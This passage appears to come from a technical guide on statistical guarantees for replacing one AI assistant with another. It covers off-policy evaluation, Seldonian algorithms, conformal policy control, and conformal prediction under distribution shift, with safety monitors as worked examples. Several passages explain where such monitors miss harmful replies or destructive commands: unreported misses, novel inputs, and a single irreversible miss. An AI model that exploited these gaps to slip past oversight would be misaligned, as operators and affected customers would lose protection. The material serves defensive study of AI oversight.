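A second family of methods trains a *value function*, a program that predicts from the current situation and action how a run will end if the new policy takes over. These methods need no likelihood ratios, but their estimates are only as accurate as the program's predictions, and the program extrapolates wherever the log has little relevant data. An ordinary value function gives no distribution-free bound.

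The *doubly robust* estimator combines the two ideas by starting from the predictions and using the weights only to correct their errors. Suppose a value function predicts failure rates of 1.1% for A and 2.8% for B in the billing example. The successor's predicted rate is 0.6 × 1.1% + 0.4 × 2.8% = 1.78%. In the log, A failed 0.1 points less often than predicted and B failed 0.2 points more often. The weighted correction is 0.5 × 1.2 × (−0.1) + 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.2 = +0.02 points, which raises the estimate to the correct rate of 1.80%. The estimate is right on average if either the weights or the predictions are right. When the predictions are good, the weights multiply only small errors, so they distort the estimate less.

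Thomas and Brunskill, in *Data-Efficient Off-Policy Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning*, extend this estimator and report errors that are often orders of magnitude smaller than those of earlier methods. These are average errors in experiments, so a company that wants a guarantee still has to allow for bad predictions and huge weights.

### What the record can leave out

All the weighting methods need overlap between the two policies. Suppose the successor can close accounts but the predecessor couldn't. The successor closes an account in 2% of conversations, always wrongly, and otherwise never fails. The predecessor's log contains no closures, so reweighting its conversations can't account for these failures. The company would estimate a misbehavior rate of zero, when the true rate is 2%.

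If the company adds up the weighted successes instead, it gets 98%. The weights now average 0.98, and the missing 2% counts against the successor. Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh prove in general that, without overlap, the weighted return is on average at or below the true return, so their lower bound remains valid. The company should put a lower bound on the success rate and subtract it from 1, even though this takes much more data than weighting the failures.

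Kuzborskij and colleagues study a popular variant, which divides by the sum of the weights instead of the number of runs. It varies less and always stays between 0 and 1. In the account-closing example, though, it divides 0.98 by 0.98 and gives a success rate of 100%. Their lower bound multiplies the estimate by a factor that shrinks as the two policies diverge. The proof assumes that each situation has exactly one right action, which suits labeling tasks better than conversation.

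Overlap can fail even when both models have the same tools. Many services never sample tokens whose probability falls below a cutoff, so the predecessor may have had no chance of writing a sentence that the successor writes often. If the predecessor had a one-in-a-million chance of taking an action, overlap holds formally, but the log probably contains no example of that action. The estimate is then usually too low, as it is when an altered model rarely makes one of the successor's mistakes.

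The logged probabilities also have to be right. Suppose the log shows that the predecessor picked A with probability 50%, but the server applied a different temperature and the real figure was 55%. The correct weight for A is then 0.6/0.55 = 1.09, but the company uses 0.6/0.5 = 1.2. This 10% error compounds, so after 20 A's in one conversation the weight is almost seven times too large. Kuzborskij and colleagues assume that the operator knows the old policy and can query it for any situation and action. That's reasonable for a company that kept the predecessor's weights and settings, but much less reasonable for one that used another firm's model through an interface that hides the probabilities.

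The estimate also requires that nothing missing from the log influenced both the choice and the outcome. Suppose that half the accounts are complicated, but the log doesn't record which. Employees who supervised the predecessor steered all the complicated ones to option B, because changing them directly often breaks them. The log still shows failure rates of 1% for A and 3% for B, so the estimate for the successor is still 1.8%. But A failed only 1% of the time because it was used only on simple accounts. If A fails on 10% of complicated accounts, and B on 1% of simple ones, then a successor that picks A 60% of the time for every account fails 4.1% of the time. This is about twice the predecessor's rate, although the estimate was slightly below that rate.

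No statistic computed from the log would reveal this. The problem does not arise with a fully automatic old model if the company stored everything the model received before it acted, since nothing else could have influenced its choices. The risk comes from employees who intervene and logs that omit part of the prompt.

### Algorithms that may decline to answer

If the company uses the same log to pick the best of many candidate successors, rather than to evaluate just one, luck distorts the choice, as it does with test results. Kuzborskij and colleagues show in experiments that choosing by raw estimates can go badly wrong, and they rank candidates by their lower bounds instead.

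Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues (2017), in *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved*, go further and make the guarantee a property of the training algorithm. They call such algorithms *Seldonian*, after Hari Seldon, a character in Isaac Asimov's *Foundation*. Let D be the data, a(D) the policy that the algorithm produces from them, and g a measure of undesirable behavior that is positive when a policy is unacceptable. The algorithm has to satisfy

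Pr(g(a(D)) ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − δ.

For the company, g could be the successor's misbehavior rate minus the predecessor's. With probability at least 1 − δ over the data, the algorithm then won't produce a successor that misbehaves more often than the predecessor. The user needs to be able to recognize misbehavior in a record, but doesn't need to know what causes it.

The more common approach is to subtract a penalty for misbehavior from the training objective. Thomas and colleagues object that someone then has to choose the size of the penalty, which the user can't work out without further data analysis. In their example, a program predicts job applicants' abilities, and the user wants its average errors for two groups to be nearly equal. Halving the right penalty leaves too much discrimination, while doubling it makes the predictions needlessly inaccurate. With little data, training with even a large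 penalty can produce a program whose average errors for the two groups are equal in the sample but very unequal in use.

Two years later, Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues described in *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines* how a Seldonian algorithm can work. It splits the data in two. *Candidate selection* uses the first part to choose a single policy predicted to perform well and pass the safety test. The *safety test* then uses the second part to compute a confidence bound on g. If the bound shows that g is at most zero, the algorithm returns the candidate. Otherwise it returns "no solution found."

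The algorithm tests only one candidate on the held-out data, so it doesn't need a union bound over all the policies it searched. If it returns no solution, the company keeps the predecessor, and any further attempts have to share δ, as with repeated tests.

UMass Amherst's *AI Safety*, a web page from the group behind the method, explains why the algorithm must be able to return "no solution found". A user may ask for something impossible, such as satisfying conflicting definitions of fairness, or may demand high confidence from very little data. An algorithm that always returned "no solution found" would meet the requirement, so an algorithm's usefulness depends on how often it returns a policy.

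Thomas and colleagues tested this on insulin dosing in a simulated patient with type 1 diabetes. The policy decides how much insulin to inject before a meal, and it must not make low blood sugar more common than it was under the old policy. A comparison algorithm used importance sampling to estimate each policy's results and returned the policy with the best estimate. The policies it returned often made low blood sugar more common, although its objective penalized this. The Seldonian algorithm never returned such a policy in 200 trials, and it found an improvement with one to five months of data. Each record covered a single day, which kept the likelihood ratios manageable.

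By the rule of three, 200 trials without a bad policy put the chance of one below 1.5% at 95% confidence, which is good evidence for this simulator. It isn't proof, because the diabetes algorithm relies on assumptions that are reasonable but false. The supplement labels it *quasi-Seldonian*, the name for algorithms that make such assumptions, for example that an average follows a bell curve exactly. That approximation is least accurate when a few huge weights dominate the average. Thomas and colleagues also state that their framework doesn't address undesirable behavior the user never considered.

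### Capping the ratio

The comparison is easier if the likelihood ratio is bounded. If no conversation is more than β times as probable under the successor as under the predecessor, the identity implies that the successor's misbehavior rate is at most β times the predecessor's. Suppose people have checked 300,000 of the predecessor's conversations and found no misbehavior. Then, with 95% confidence, the predecessor's rate is below 0.001% and, if β is 10, the successor's is below 0.01%.

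*Conformal Policy Control* turns this observation into a method. It leaves both models as they are and blends them when the assistant answers. In each situation, the blend gives every reply a probability proportional to

the smaller of π(a|s) and β · π₀(a|s).

With a very small β the blend is the predecessor, and with a very large β it is the successor. Suppose a parent asks about medicine for a child, there are three possible replies, and β is 2:

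| Reply | Predecessor | Successor | Ratio | Blend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refer the parent to a pharmacist | 70% | 50% | 0.71 | 69.4% |
| Quote the leaflet | 29% | 20% | 0.69 | 27.8% |
| Calculate a dose | 1% | 30% | 30 | 2.8% |

The formula reduces the third reply from 30% to 2%, and rescaling the three numbers to add up to 100% raises it to 2.8%. To produce these probabilities, the company can use *rejection sampling*. It draws a reply from the successor and always keeps it if the ratio is at most 2. If the reply calculates a dose, the company keeps it with probability 2/30 and otherwise draws again. The company doesn't need a list of all possible replies, but it has to keep the predecessor running to compute the ratios.

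The blend also handles missing overlap bluntly. If the predecessor could never take an action, β · π₀ is zero, so the blend never takes it either. Such a cap prevents a successor from closing accounts wrongly, but only by blocking all use of its new tool.

To choose β, the method weights each graded record from the predecessor by the ratio between the blend and the predecessor. As in conformal risk control, it then adds one imaginary record with the worst possible loss and the largest weight that could occur. Suppose the company accepts a failure rate of 3% and has 999 records. At some β, the records' weights add up to 999, the failures account for 24 of that total, and the largest possible weight is 5. The cautious estimate is (24 + 5)/(999 + 5), or 2.9%, which is below 3%, so this β passes. The search starts from the smallest β and stops before the first one that fails. Every smaller β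 has to pass too, because simply picking the largest β that passes would again favor lucky estimates.

The resulting guarantee concerns the expected loss. If α is the target and B the largest possible loss, the expected loss is at most

α + max(α, B − α) · ε,

where ε measures how much the chosen β changes, in relative terms, when one calibration record replaces another. With α = 5%, B = 1 and ε = 0.02, the limit is 6.9%. Like the guarantee of conformal risk control, this is an average over calibration sets and situations. The theorem also requires that the predecessor's own risk is at most α, which the company has to establish separately.

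The proof assumes exact weights, and computing them takes too long in practice. The experiments therefore use approximations, including the largest weight in a sample as a stand-in for the largest possible one. The paper reports three:

- On medical questions, it filtered false claims out of answers by GPT-3.5-Turbo. The share of false claims among those it kept stayed at or below every target, and it kept at least as many true claims as the older methods did. This tests a generalized form of conformal risk control that the paper also introduces, and no policy changes in it.
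- On three tables of data, about a robot arm, the noise of an airfoil and the use of healthcare, a program chose which records to learn from next while avoiding records that broke an artificial rule. The method kept violations at the 20% target. In some cases the program's predictions even ended up better than without the limit.
- In a synthetic version of protein design, a small language model proposed sequences of 32 tokens. Without control, more than 80% of its proposals soon broke the rules. The method kept the share near the chosen target, and with targets above 60% the search went slightly better than with no control.

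These results support the calibration, but at risk levels of 20% or 60%, so they are weak evidence for a customer service company that needs 0.1%. Long runs are also a problem. In the billing example, a typical 300-step run from the successor is 420 times as probable under the successor as under the predecessor. With a cap of 10 on whole runs, the sampler would keep about one such run in 42, so the blend would either stay close to the predecessor or need many draws.

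Finally, the ratio between two policies corrects only for the change in the model's own choices. *Conformal Policy Control* assumes a stationary environment, meaning that the same situations arrive in the same proportions and the world responds to a given action as before. The cancellation in the weights depends on the same assumption. If the hospital chain signs up after the company has collected its log, half the questions become medical, and neither model's probabilities reflect that change. The paper advises recalibrating when situations begin to shift, or accepting a gap in the guarantee. Recalibrating requires graded conversations from the new mix of customers, which the company doesn't yet have when the hospital chain signs up.

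## Correcting for a shift that is known or can be observed

When a new customer signs up, the company has no graded conversations from that customer, but it may know what the customer will ask about. *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues, 2019) shows how to use that knowledge to adjust a threshold set on old data. The method, *weighted conformal prediction*, weights each calibration score by the probability of its situation in deployment divided by the probability of that situation in calibration.

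### Weighting the calibration scores

Suppose the company also sells an office assistant and calibrated that assistant's monitor on 1,000 harmful replies. At the time, coding made up 10% of tasks and accounted for 100 of the harmful replies. Then a software firm signs up, and coding rises to 50% of tasks.

With a 1% target, the ordinary conformal threshold is the 991st score, so the monitor misses nine of the calibration replies. Suppose five of the nine are about coding. The monitor then misses 5% of harmful coding replies (5 of 100) and 0.44% of the others (4 of 900). If harm is equally common in both kinds of task, the overall miss rate rises to 2.7% once coding is half the traffic.

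The weight of a situation s is w(s) = Q(s)/P(s). For coding it is 0.5/0.1 = 5, and for everything else 0.5/0.9 = 0.56. The weights of the 1,000 calibration replies add up to 1,000, and the new reply adds its own weight to that total. The company ranks the calibration replies from most to least suspicious and goes down the list until it has covered 99% of the total weight.

If the new reply is about coding, the total weight is 1,005, and the remaining 1% is 10.05. The new reply uses 5 of that, which leaves 5.05 for calibration replies below the threshold, enough for one coding reply or nine others. The old threshold left out replies with a combined weight of 27.2, so the monitor now has to flag many more replies.

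The proof adapts the rank argument. Suppose we see all 1,001 harmful replies but don't know which one is new. Without a shift, each is equally likely to be the new one. With a shift, the probability that reply i is the new one is proportional to

Q(sᵢ) × (the product of P(sⱼ) over all the other replies) = w(sᵢ) × (the product of P(sⱼ) over all replies).

The last product is the same whichever reply is new, so it cancels. Reply i is therefore the new one with probability w(sᵢ) divided by the sum of all the weights, and the new reply falls within the top 99% of the weight at least 99% of the time. Any common factor in the weights also cancels, so the same two weights work even if coding replies are harmful more often than others, provided the chance of harm in each situation stays the same.

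### Fewer examples than it seems

The monitor now depends heavily on 100 coding replies. As with reweighted logs, the effective sample size measures the loss:

(sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights) = 1,000² / 2,778 = 360.

The company's 1,000 examples are worth about as much as 360 from the new mix. Tibshirani and colleagues checked this rule of thumb by running the ordinary method on unshifted data, with the sample cut down to the effective size. The ordinary method's coverage varied between calibration sets about as much as the weighted method's did.

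*Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift* (2026) proves that no method can avoid this loss, because a penalty based on the *chi-squared divergence* (the mean squared weight minus 1) is intrinsic to the shift. The penalty is still milder than in bounds based on the largest weight, which would treat the company's 1,000 examples as 200. The paper also shows how a stricter target gives the weighted threshold a PAC guarantee for a single calibration set, which a company that calibrates once a year would want.

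If coding had made up only 1% of tasks at calibration, its weight would be 50. A new coding reply would then carry more than 1% of the total weight, which is the most the monitor may leave out, so the monitor would have to flag every coding reply. The company would need about 4,950 harmful examples before the monitor could let any coding reply through.

If the assistant starts to accept photographs, overlap fails, and the weight of each photograph is a positive number divided by zero. *Conformal Inference of Counterfactuals and Individual Treatment Effects* (2020) treats this weight as infinite, so the prediction set includes every possible answer. The monitor would then flag every reply to a photograph, and the guarantee would still hold, but only because people would review all those replies.

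### When the company has to estimate the weights

The two weights in the coding example are calculated from two percentages. They are correct only if the software firm's coding tasks resemble earlier coding tasks, because a single weight for a whole group can't account for a change within that group.

For finer differences, Tibshirani and colleagues train a classifier to tell calibration situations from deployment situations. If the classifier estimates probability p that a situation came from deployment, that situation's weight is p/(1 − p), so a conversation with a probability of 80% gets a weight of 4. The classifier needs examples of what the new customer asks, but nobody has to grade the replies.

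They tested this on 1,503 measurements of noise from aircraft wing sections, each described by five numbers, with a coverage target of 90%. Without a shift, the ordinary method covered 90.2% of cases. When they resampled the test data to favor some conditions over others, its coverage fell to 82.2%. Using the true weights raised coverage to 90.8%, and using estimated weights raised it to 91.0%.

One version of the classifier sometimes gave a case a 100% probability of coming from the shifted data, which made its weight infinite. Tibshirani and colleagues therefore kept the probabilities between 1% and 99%. This is sensible when the 100% is a quirk of the classifier. But if the case really is unlike anything in the calibration data, the limit removes the only warning the method gives.

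Errors in the weights reduce coverage. *Conformal Inference of Counterfactuals and Individual Treatment Effects* proves that the loss is at most

½ × Σ P(s) · |estimated w(s) − true w(s)|.

*Calibrated for Which Policy?* (2026) derives a similar bound from the fact that weights that are wrong for the real deployment distribution are correct for some other one, so the guarantee holds there. Moving from that other distribution to the real one changes the chance of a miss by at most the *total variation distance* between them, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any one event.

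Suppose the company expects 45% coding tasks and gets 50%. The formula adds the difference of 5 percentage points to the limit on the miss rate, raising it from 1% to 6%. That is far too pessimistic here, because coding tasks are only 1.11 times as common as the company assumed, so the true miss rate can't exceed 1.11%. But if the forecast leaves out a new tool that accounts for 5% of harmful replies, the monitor may miss all of those, and the miss rate can reach nearly 6%.

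### Weights for text

Prompts are much harder to compare than wing sections. *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2026) argues that estimating likelihood ratios directly from text is infeasible because there are so many possible prompts. A classifier may also separate old prompts from new ones so well that nearly all the weight falls on the new case.

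Their method runs each prompt through an *embedding model*, which turns text into a list of numbers (384 in the main experiments) so that prompts with similar meanings get similar lists. A classifier then estimates the weights from these lists. Finally, the method replaces the new prompt's weight with the largest weight in the calibration set, so that one unusual prompt can't force the answer set to include everything.

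Lin and colleagues tested this on a version of MMLU, a standard multiple-choice benchmark, that has 17 subjects and six options per question. They calibrated on one subject and tested on another, for all 272 ordered pairs, with 16 open models and a 90% coverage target. With ordinary conformal prediction, every model's coverage fell well below 90% on some pairs, and several models fell below 90% on more than half. The new method raised the median coverage of all 16 models and made large shortfalls rarer, though some pairs still fell short of 90%. It helped most where coverage had been lowest, and its answer sets were modestly larger.

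This improvement is useful, but its guarantee is weaker. A mathematics question can't come from a pool of law questions, so the true weights would be infinite and the uncapped method would list all six options. The cap avoids this by relying on similarity instead of overlap. The guarantee is now 90% minus a gap that depends on how differently the model's scores behave on the old and new prompts. Lin and colleagues show that the gap is small if prompts with similar embeddings produce similar scores. The company can't measure the gap without graded answers from the new subject, which it doesn't have.

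Reweighting situations also can't correct for a change in the model. *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift* (2026) kept the tasks fixed and varied the temperature and the *quantization*, which stores a model's parameters with fewer bits. Across eight small models and four datasets, tests that used the same settings for calibration and deployment substantially overstated reliability under other settings. The mix of situations hadn't changed, so reweighting would have given every situation a weight of 1 and corrected nothing. Replacing the predecessor with the successor is a much larger change of this kind, so the company still has to recalibrate.

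### Any distribution, if the company knows it

Weighted conformal prediction assumes that the calibration examples come from one distribution and the new case from another, independently. Prinster, Stanton and colleagues (2024), in *Conformal Validity Guarantees Exist for Any Data Distribution*, prove that the method extends to data with any dependence between items, as long as the data have a joint probability density f. They again ask which of the observed items is the new one:

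probability that item i is the new one = Σ f(orderings with item i last) / Σ f(all orderings).

If every ordering is equally probable, each item gets a weight of 1/(n + 1), as in the ordinary method. Under covariate shift, the formula reduces to the weights above. Prinster and colleagues conclude that validity doesn't require exchangeability, which only makes the weights practical to compute.

Without such a simplification, ten calibration examples and one new case have about 40 million orderings. With 1,000 examples, the number has more than 2,500 digits.

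The company also has to know f. For the monitor, f would have to describe how next month's requests depend on this month's, including requests from customers who haven't signed up yet. Because f also describes outcomes, a company that knew all of it could calculate the chance that the next reply is harmful and wouldn't need conformal prediction.

The theorem is useful when the unknown parts of f cancel. Prinster and colleagues study programs that choose their next experiment based on earlier results. The relation between an experiment and its outcome stays fixed, so it cancels. Only the probabilities with which the program chose its experiments remain, and its operator knows those. In simulated protein design, simpler methods fell below the target coverage. A version that accounted for the last three or four rounds of choices stayed at the target for all ten rounds, but some of its intervals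 were infinitely wide. The company could use this method if its own software picks which conversations to test next, but not for customers' questions, which it doesn't choose.

### Adjusting after each mistake

Even if the company can't predict a shift, it may be able to react to it. Suppose the assistant gives the switchboard a shortlist of departments for each customer's question, and the company wants the right department to be missing at most 10% of the time. Staff find out within minutes whether the right department was on the list.

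Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, replace the fixed target α with a working level αₜ that changes after each question:

αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(α − errₜ).

Here errₜ is 1 if the list missed the right department and 0 if not, and γ is the step size. Gibbs and Candès used a γ of 0.005 in their experiments. The method builds each list by ordinary conformal prediction, with the working level αₜ as the target. With α at 10%, a correct list raises the working level by 0.05 percentage points, which makes later lists slightly shorter, and a miss lowers it by 0.45 points, so one miss cancels out nine correct lists. If the working level falls below zero, the list includes every department.

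Suppose a product recall brings in unfamiliar questions, and the lists start to miss 30% of the time. The working level then falls by an average of 0.1 percentage points per question. After about 50 questions it has dropped from 10% to 5%, and the lists are longer.

The method guarantees a long-run error rate for any sequence of questions, even one that an adversary chose. The proof has two steps. First, the working level can't go far below zero, because a list of every department can't miss, and each correct list pushes the level up again. In the same way, it can't go far above 1, because the lists are then empty and always miss. It therefore stays between −γ and 1 + γ. Second, adding up all the updates over T questions gives

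final level − starting level = γ × (αT − number of misses).

The left side is bounded, so the number of misses can never be far from αT. Gibbs and Candès state the result as

|share of misses − α| ≤ (max(α₁, 1 − α₁) + γ) / (γT).

With a starting level of 10%, the right side is 181/T, or 1.8 percentage points after 10,000 questions. Most of that allowance is for too few misses. By the same equation, misses can exceed 10% of T by at most 21, so 10,000 questions can produce at most 1,021 misses, whatever customers ask.

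That guarantee is impressive for a switchboard, where a miss delays a customer by a few minutes, but it allows misses to cluster. After a long run of easy questions, the working level may be far above 10%, so the first hard questions get short lists.

Gibbs and Candès tested the method on stock market volatility and on county vote counts from the 2020 US presidential election. They ordered roughly 3,000 counties by time zone to approximate the order in which results arrive on election night. A fixed 90% target failed badly when the counts moved from one time zone to the next, while the adaptive method's coverage stayed near 90%. In both tests, the method received the true answer after every prediction, which it requires. Gibbs and Candès leave delayed answers and answers that arrive in large batches to later work.

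The monitor for harmful replies gets less complete feedback. Reviewers see the replies it flags, but the company learns about a harmful reply it missed only if somebody complains. If half of all misses go unreported, the rule will hold the reported miss rate at 1% while the true rate is about 2%.

### A failure that can happen only once

Suppose the successor can run commands on customers' databases, and a monitor blocks commands that look destructive. A single destructive command that the monitor misses can permanently erase a customer's records.

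The company could set both the target and the starting level to zero. The monitor then blocks any command that looks at least as suspicious as the least suspicious destructive command in the calibration data. A destructive command that looks less suspicious than that still gets through. The working level falls below zero only after this miss, and from then on the monitor blocks everything. The adaptive rule's guarantee allows one miss in total in this case, so it still holds even though that miss destroyed the customer's records.

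A long-run guarantee limits the share of errors in a whole sequence, while a next-case guarantee limits the chance that the next case will be an error. For this reason, *Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) describes the adaptive guarantee as weaker. Gibbs and Candès need extra assumptions, including that the shift is small, to say anything about the error rate at a single step. Weighted conformal prediction gives a next-case guarantee. With correct weights, it would stop the next destructive command with 99% probability, averaged over calibration sets and over the commands that deployment produces. But the company can get correct weights only if it knows, before any damage occurs, how the new mix of commands differs from the old one.

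Practice runs could supply feedback earlier. If the successor first runs each command on a copy of the database, the monitor can learn from a miss that harms no one. The company then has to assume that the copy behaves like the original and that the successor behaves the same way with both.

### The knowledge behind each method

In the blog post *Loving, hating, and sometimes misinterpreting conformal prediction for medical decisions*, Jessica objects to papers that suggest these methods handle shifts without further assumptions. She writes that there is no "knowledge-free" way around violations of the usual assumptions. Even the method she considers least demanding, from later work by Gibbs and others, requires the user to specify a class of shifts in advance.

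Each method above relies on some such knowledge:

| Method | What the company has to know | What it gets |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted conformal prediction | How much likelier each situation is in deployment, and that outcomes in each situation haven't changed | A next-case guarantee |
| The same, with estimated weights | Ungraded situations from deployment, and a limit on the error in the weights | A next-case guarantee, minus a loss from that error |
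| Lin and colleagues' method | Ungraded prompts from deployment, and that similar embeddings mean similar scores | A next-case guarantee, minus a gap it can't measure |
| Prinster and colleagues' theorem | The joint distribution of all the data, or every part of it that doesn't cancel | A next-case guarantee |
| Adaptive conformal inference | The true outcome after each prediction | A long-run guarantee |

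Jessica's objection is correct for guarantees about the next case. If the company in the photograph example knows nothing about a new kind of situation, the only safe prediction set contains every answer. Adaptive conformal inference is not a counterexample, although its theorem holds without assumptions about how the data arise. The method requires observing the outcomes, and the theorem can do without assumptions only because it gives no guarantee about the next case.

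Jessica also criticizes the opposite mistake of dismissing all conformal methods because the simplest one fails under a shift. A company that can count its new customer's coding tasks knows something about the shift, and weighting is a good way to use that knowledge. *Conformal prediction beyond exchangeability* (2022) explains that weighting requires the shift to affect only the mix of situations, and the company to know the likelihood ratio or approximate it well. Often the company can't be sure of either condition, and can claim at most that deployment won't differ from the test by more than some amount.

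## Worst-case bounds when only the size of the shift is known

Suppose the company has certified that the successor misbehaves in at most 0.1% of situations under the test distribution P. It doesn't know how deployment will differ, but it is willing to assume that the deployment distribution Q lies within a stated distance of P, called the *radius*. A worst-case bound is the highest misbehavior rate possible under any such Q. The company needs neither likelihood ratios nor feedback to compute this bound, but the result depends heavily on which measure of distance it uses.

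### Four limits on a shift

Let p be the failure rate under P and q the rate under Q. Sorting conversations into passes and failures discards information, so it can't make P and Q look more different. *Robust Validation* (Cauchois, Gupta and colleagues, 2020) uses this fact to reduce the worst case to a problem with one unknown, q. The company only has to find how far q can rise above p before the divergence between the two pass/fail splits reaches the radius.

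The simplest way to limit the shift is to bound the likelihood ratio. If no event is more than 10 times as probable under Q as under P, failures are at most 10 times as common under Q, so q is at most 1%.

The chi-squared divergence (the mean squared likelihood ratio under P, minus 1) tolerates large ratios if they are rare. For a pass/fail split it equals (q − p)²/(p(1 − p)). Setting this to 1 gives

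q = p + √(p(1 − p)) = 3.3%.

In this worst case, every failure has become about 33 times as common.

The *Kullback-Leibler divergence* of Q from P is the logarithm of the likelihood ratio, averaged over Q. For a pass/fail split it is

q · ln(q/p) + (1 − q) · ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)).

No simple formula gives q, but trying values shows that the expression reaches 0.1 when q is 3.75%.

The total variation distance between the old and new distributions limits how much the probability of any event can change, including the event that a reply fails. A distance of 0.05 can therefore raise a failure rate of 0.1% to at most 5.1%.

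If the company has 95% confidence in the 0.1%, it has the same confidence in each of these limits, provided the radius is right. More testing lowers some of them much more than others:

| Limit on the shift | Worst rate, starting from 0.1% | Worst rate, starting from 0.001% |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood ratio at most 10 | 1% | 0.01% |
| Chi-squared divergence at most 1 | 3.3% | 0.32% |
| Kullback-Leibler divergence at most 0.1 | 3.75% | 1.6% |
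| Total variation distance at most 0.05 | 5.1% | 5.0% |

The last column requires about 300,000 clean conversations instead of 3,000. The larger sample lowers the bound a hundredfold when the limit is on the likelihood ratio, but hardly at all when it is on total variation.

The four limits in the table are different assumptions, so the table doesn't show which measure is best. For a fair comparison, take two shifts from earlier examples and measure each of them in all four ways. When the hospital chain signs up, medical questions grow from 5% to 50% of traffic. When the Welsh council signs up, Welsh conversations grow from 0.01% to 10%. Starting from 0.1%, the worst cases are:

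| Measure | Hospital chain: size of shift | Worst rate | Welsh council: size of shift | Worst rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood ratio | 10 | 1% | 1,000 | 100% |
| Chi-squared | 4.3 | 6.6% | 99.8 | 32% |
| Kullback-Leibler | 0.83 | 19% | 0.60 | 15% |
| Total variation | 0.45 | 45% | 0.10 | 10% |

The likelihood ratio gives the lowest bound for the hospital, because a fairly common topic becomes ten times as common. For the council, total variation gives the lowest bound, because a very rare kind of conversation becomes a thousand times as common but still makes up only a tenth of all conversations. A company that can justify several limits may use whichever bound is lowest.

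All of these bounds are pessimistic. In the earlier example, the true rate after the hospital chain signed up was just over 0.1%. The bounds are higher because they assume the growth falls on exactly the situations where the model fails.

### Finite limits and novel situations

Suppose the company lets its text-only assistant accept photographs, and 5% of conversations include one. The likelihood ratio for those conversations is infinite, as it was for the weighted monitor. The chi-squared and Kullback-Leibler divergences are infinite too, and would be even if only one conversation in a million included a photograph. A company that states a finite limit on any of these three measures has therefore assumed, perhaps unintentionally, that nothing novel will happen.

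Cauchois and colleagues build this assumption into their theory, which covers only divergences that become infinite in such cases. Total variation stays finite. The photographs add 0.05 to the distance and 5 percentage points to the bound, as much as they would add to the failure rate if the assistant failed on every one. The bound is valid, but it is the same whether the photographs show receipts or suspicious moles.

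### Thresholds with a margin

Cauchois and colleagues developed their method for conformal prediction, where it leads to a stricter threshold. Suppose the company wants its monitor to miss at most 1% of harmful replies under every Q within the radius. It works backward to find the calibration miss rate whose worst case is 1%. By the 1/(n + 1) limit, a stricter miss rate takes more harmful examples:

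| Limit on the shift in harmful replies | Miss rate needed under P | Harmful examples needed |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood ratio at most 10 | 0.1% | 999 |
| Chi-squared divergence at most 1 | 0.0098% | about 10,200 |
| Kullback-Leibler divergence at most 0.1 | 0.000017% | about 6 million |
| Total variation distance at most 0.05 | none is low enough | no number is enough |

The last row follows because a shift can lower coverage by as much as the total variation distance. *Distributionally Robust Predictive Runtime Verification under Spatio-Temporal Logic Specifications* (2025) uses the same rule. At a distance of 0.05, only a threshold that flags everything can guarantee 99% coverage.

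The method is more practical at looser targets and smaller radii. Cauchois and colleagues tested it on nine standard data sets with artificially shifted test data, using a 95% target and a chi-squared radius of 0.01. On five of the data sets, the coverage of ordinary conformal prediction fell below the target, while the robust method's average coverage stayed above it. The measured divergences on those five ranged from 0.02 to 3.65, all larger than the radius. This suggests that typical shifts do much less harm than the worst shift of the same size, but that is not a safe assumption when an attacker chooses the shift.

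### Calibration data from several periods

So far all the calibration data has come from one distribution. In practice the company may have some examples from before a change and some from after it. Barber, Candès, Ramdas and Tibshirani cover this case with the *coverage-gap theorem* in *Conformal prediction beyond exchangeability*. The company gives each calibration example i a weight wᵢ between 0 and 1, and the new case a weight of 1. It has to fix the weights without looking at the data. The theorem then guarantees that

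coverage ≥ 1 − α − Σ w̃ᵢ · dᵢ,

where w̃ᵢ is wᵢ divided by the sum of all the weights, including the new case's. The term dᵢ is the total variation distance between the whole data sequence and the same sequence with example i and the new case swapped. If the data are exchangeable, swapping changes nothing, every dᵢ is zero, and the ordinary guarantee returns.

Suppose 499 of the monitor's 999 harmful examples date from before the assistant got its web-search tool, and the other 500 from after. Assume the examples are independent and the recent ones come from the same distribution as next month's. The old ones could be completely different, so their dᵢ could be as high as 1. With equal weights, coverage could fall by up to 50 percentage points. If the company gives each old example a weight of 0.01, their share of the total weight falls to just under 1%, and the monitor still catches at least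 98% of harmful replies.

The company could drop the old examples without losing any coverage, but it may not know whether the tool changed anything. If the tool changed nothing, the weighted monitor keeps the full 99% guarantee. Weighting by estimated likelihood ratios doesn't ensure this, because those weights can introduce an error where there was no shift. Angelopoulos and colleagues also suggest giving more weight to recent data.

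The theorem also holds in a stronger form, where dᵢ measures the distance between scores instead of whole conversations. For example, if customers start typing in capitals, new conversations become easy to tell from old ones. But if the monitor ignores capitals, the scores don't change and coverage doesn't suffer.

*Conformal prediction beyond exchangeability* tests the weighting on 3,444 measurements of electricity transfers between two Australian states over two and a half years. With a 90% target, the ordinary method covered 85.2% of cases. Weights that shrank by 1% with each step into the past raised this to 89.0%, with intervals about 7% wider. When the data was shuffled to make it exchangeable, the ordinary method covered 89.9%, so the lost coverage on the original data came from changes over time.

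The theorem helps less when the target is strict. For independent data, dᵢ can be almost twice the total variation distance between example i and the new case. If every calibration example is 0.05 away, the theorem allows a loss of nearly 10 percentage points, twice what the direct calculation above gives. Some uses with a 90% target can tolerate either loss, but both are far larger than the 1% of harmful replies the monitor is allowed to miss.

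### Similar situations and similar failure rates

Total variation treats any change to a prompt as a complete replacement, so if every customer starts adding "please" to every request, the distance can be close to 1. *Wasserstein distance* instead measures how far the situations have moved. It is the smallest average distance that probability has to move to turn P into Q. To use it, the company needs a way to measure the distance between two situations, for example with an embedding model.

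Suppose the chance of failure r(s) changes by at most L for each unit of distance. Then

R(Q) ≤ R(P) + L × (Wasserstein distance from P to Q).

This formula allows novel situations as long as they can be mapped into the representation. A photograph could be mapped this way if the embedding model handles both pictures and text. But L must be modest, meaning that similar situations must have similar chances of failure.

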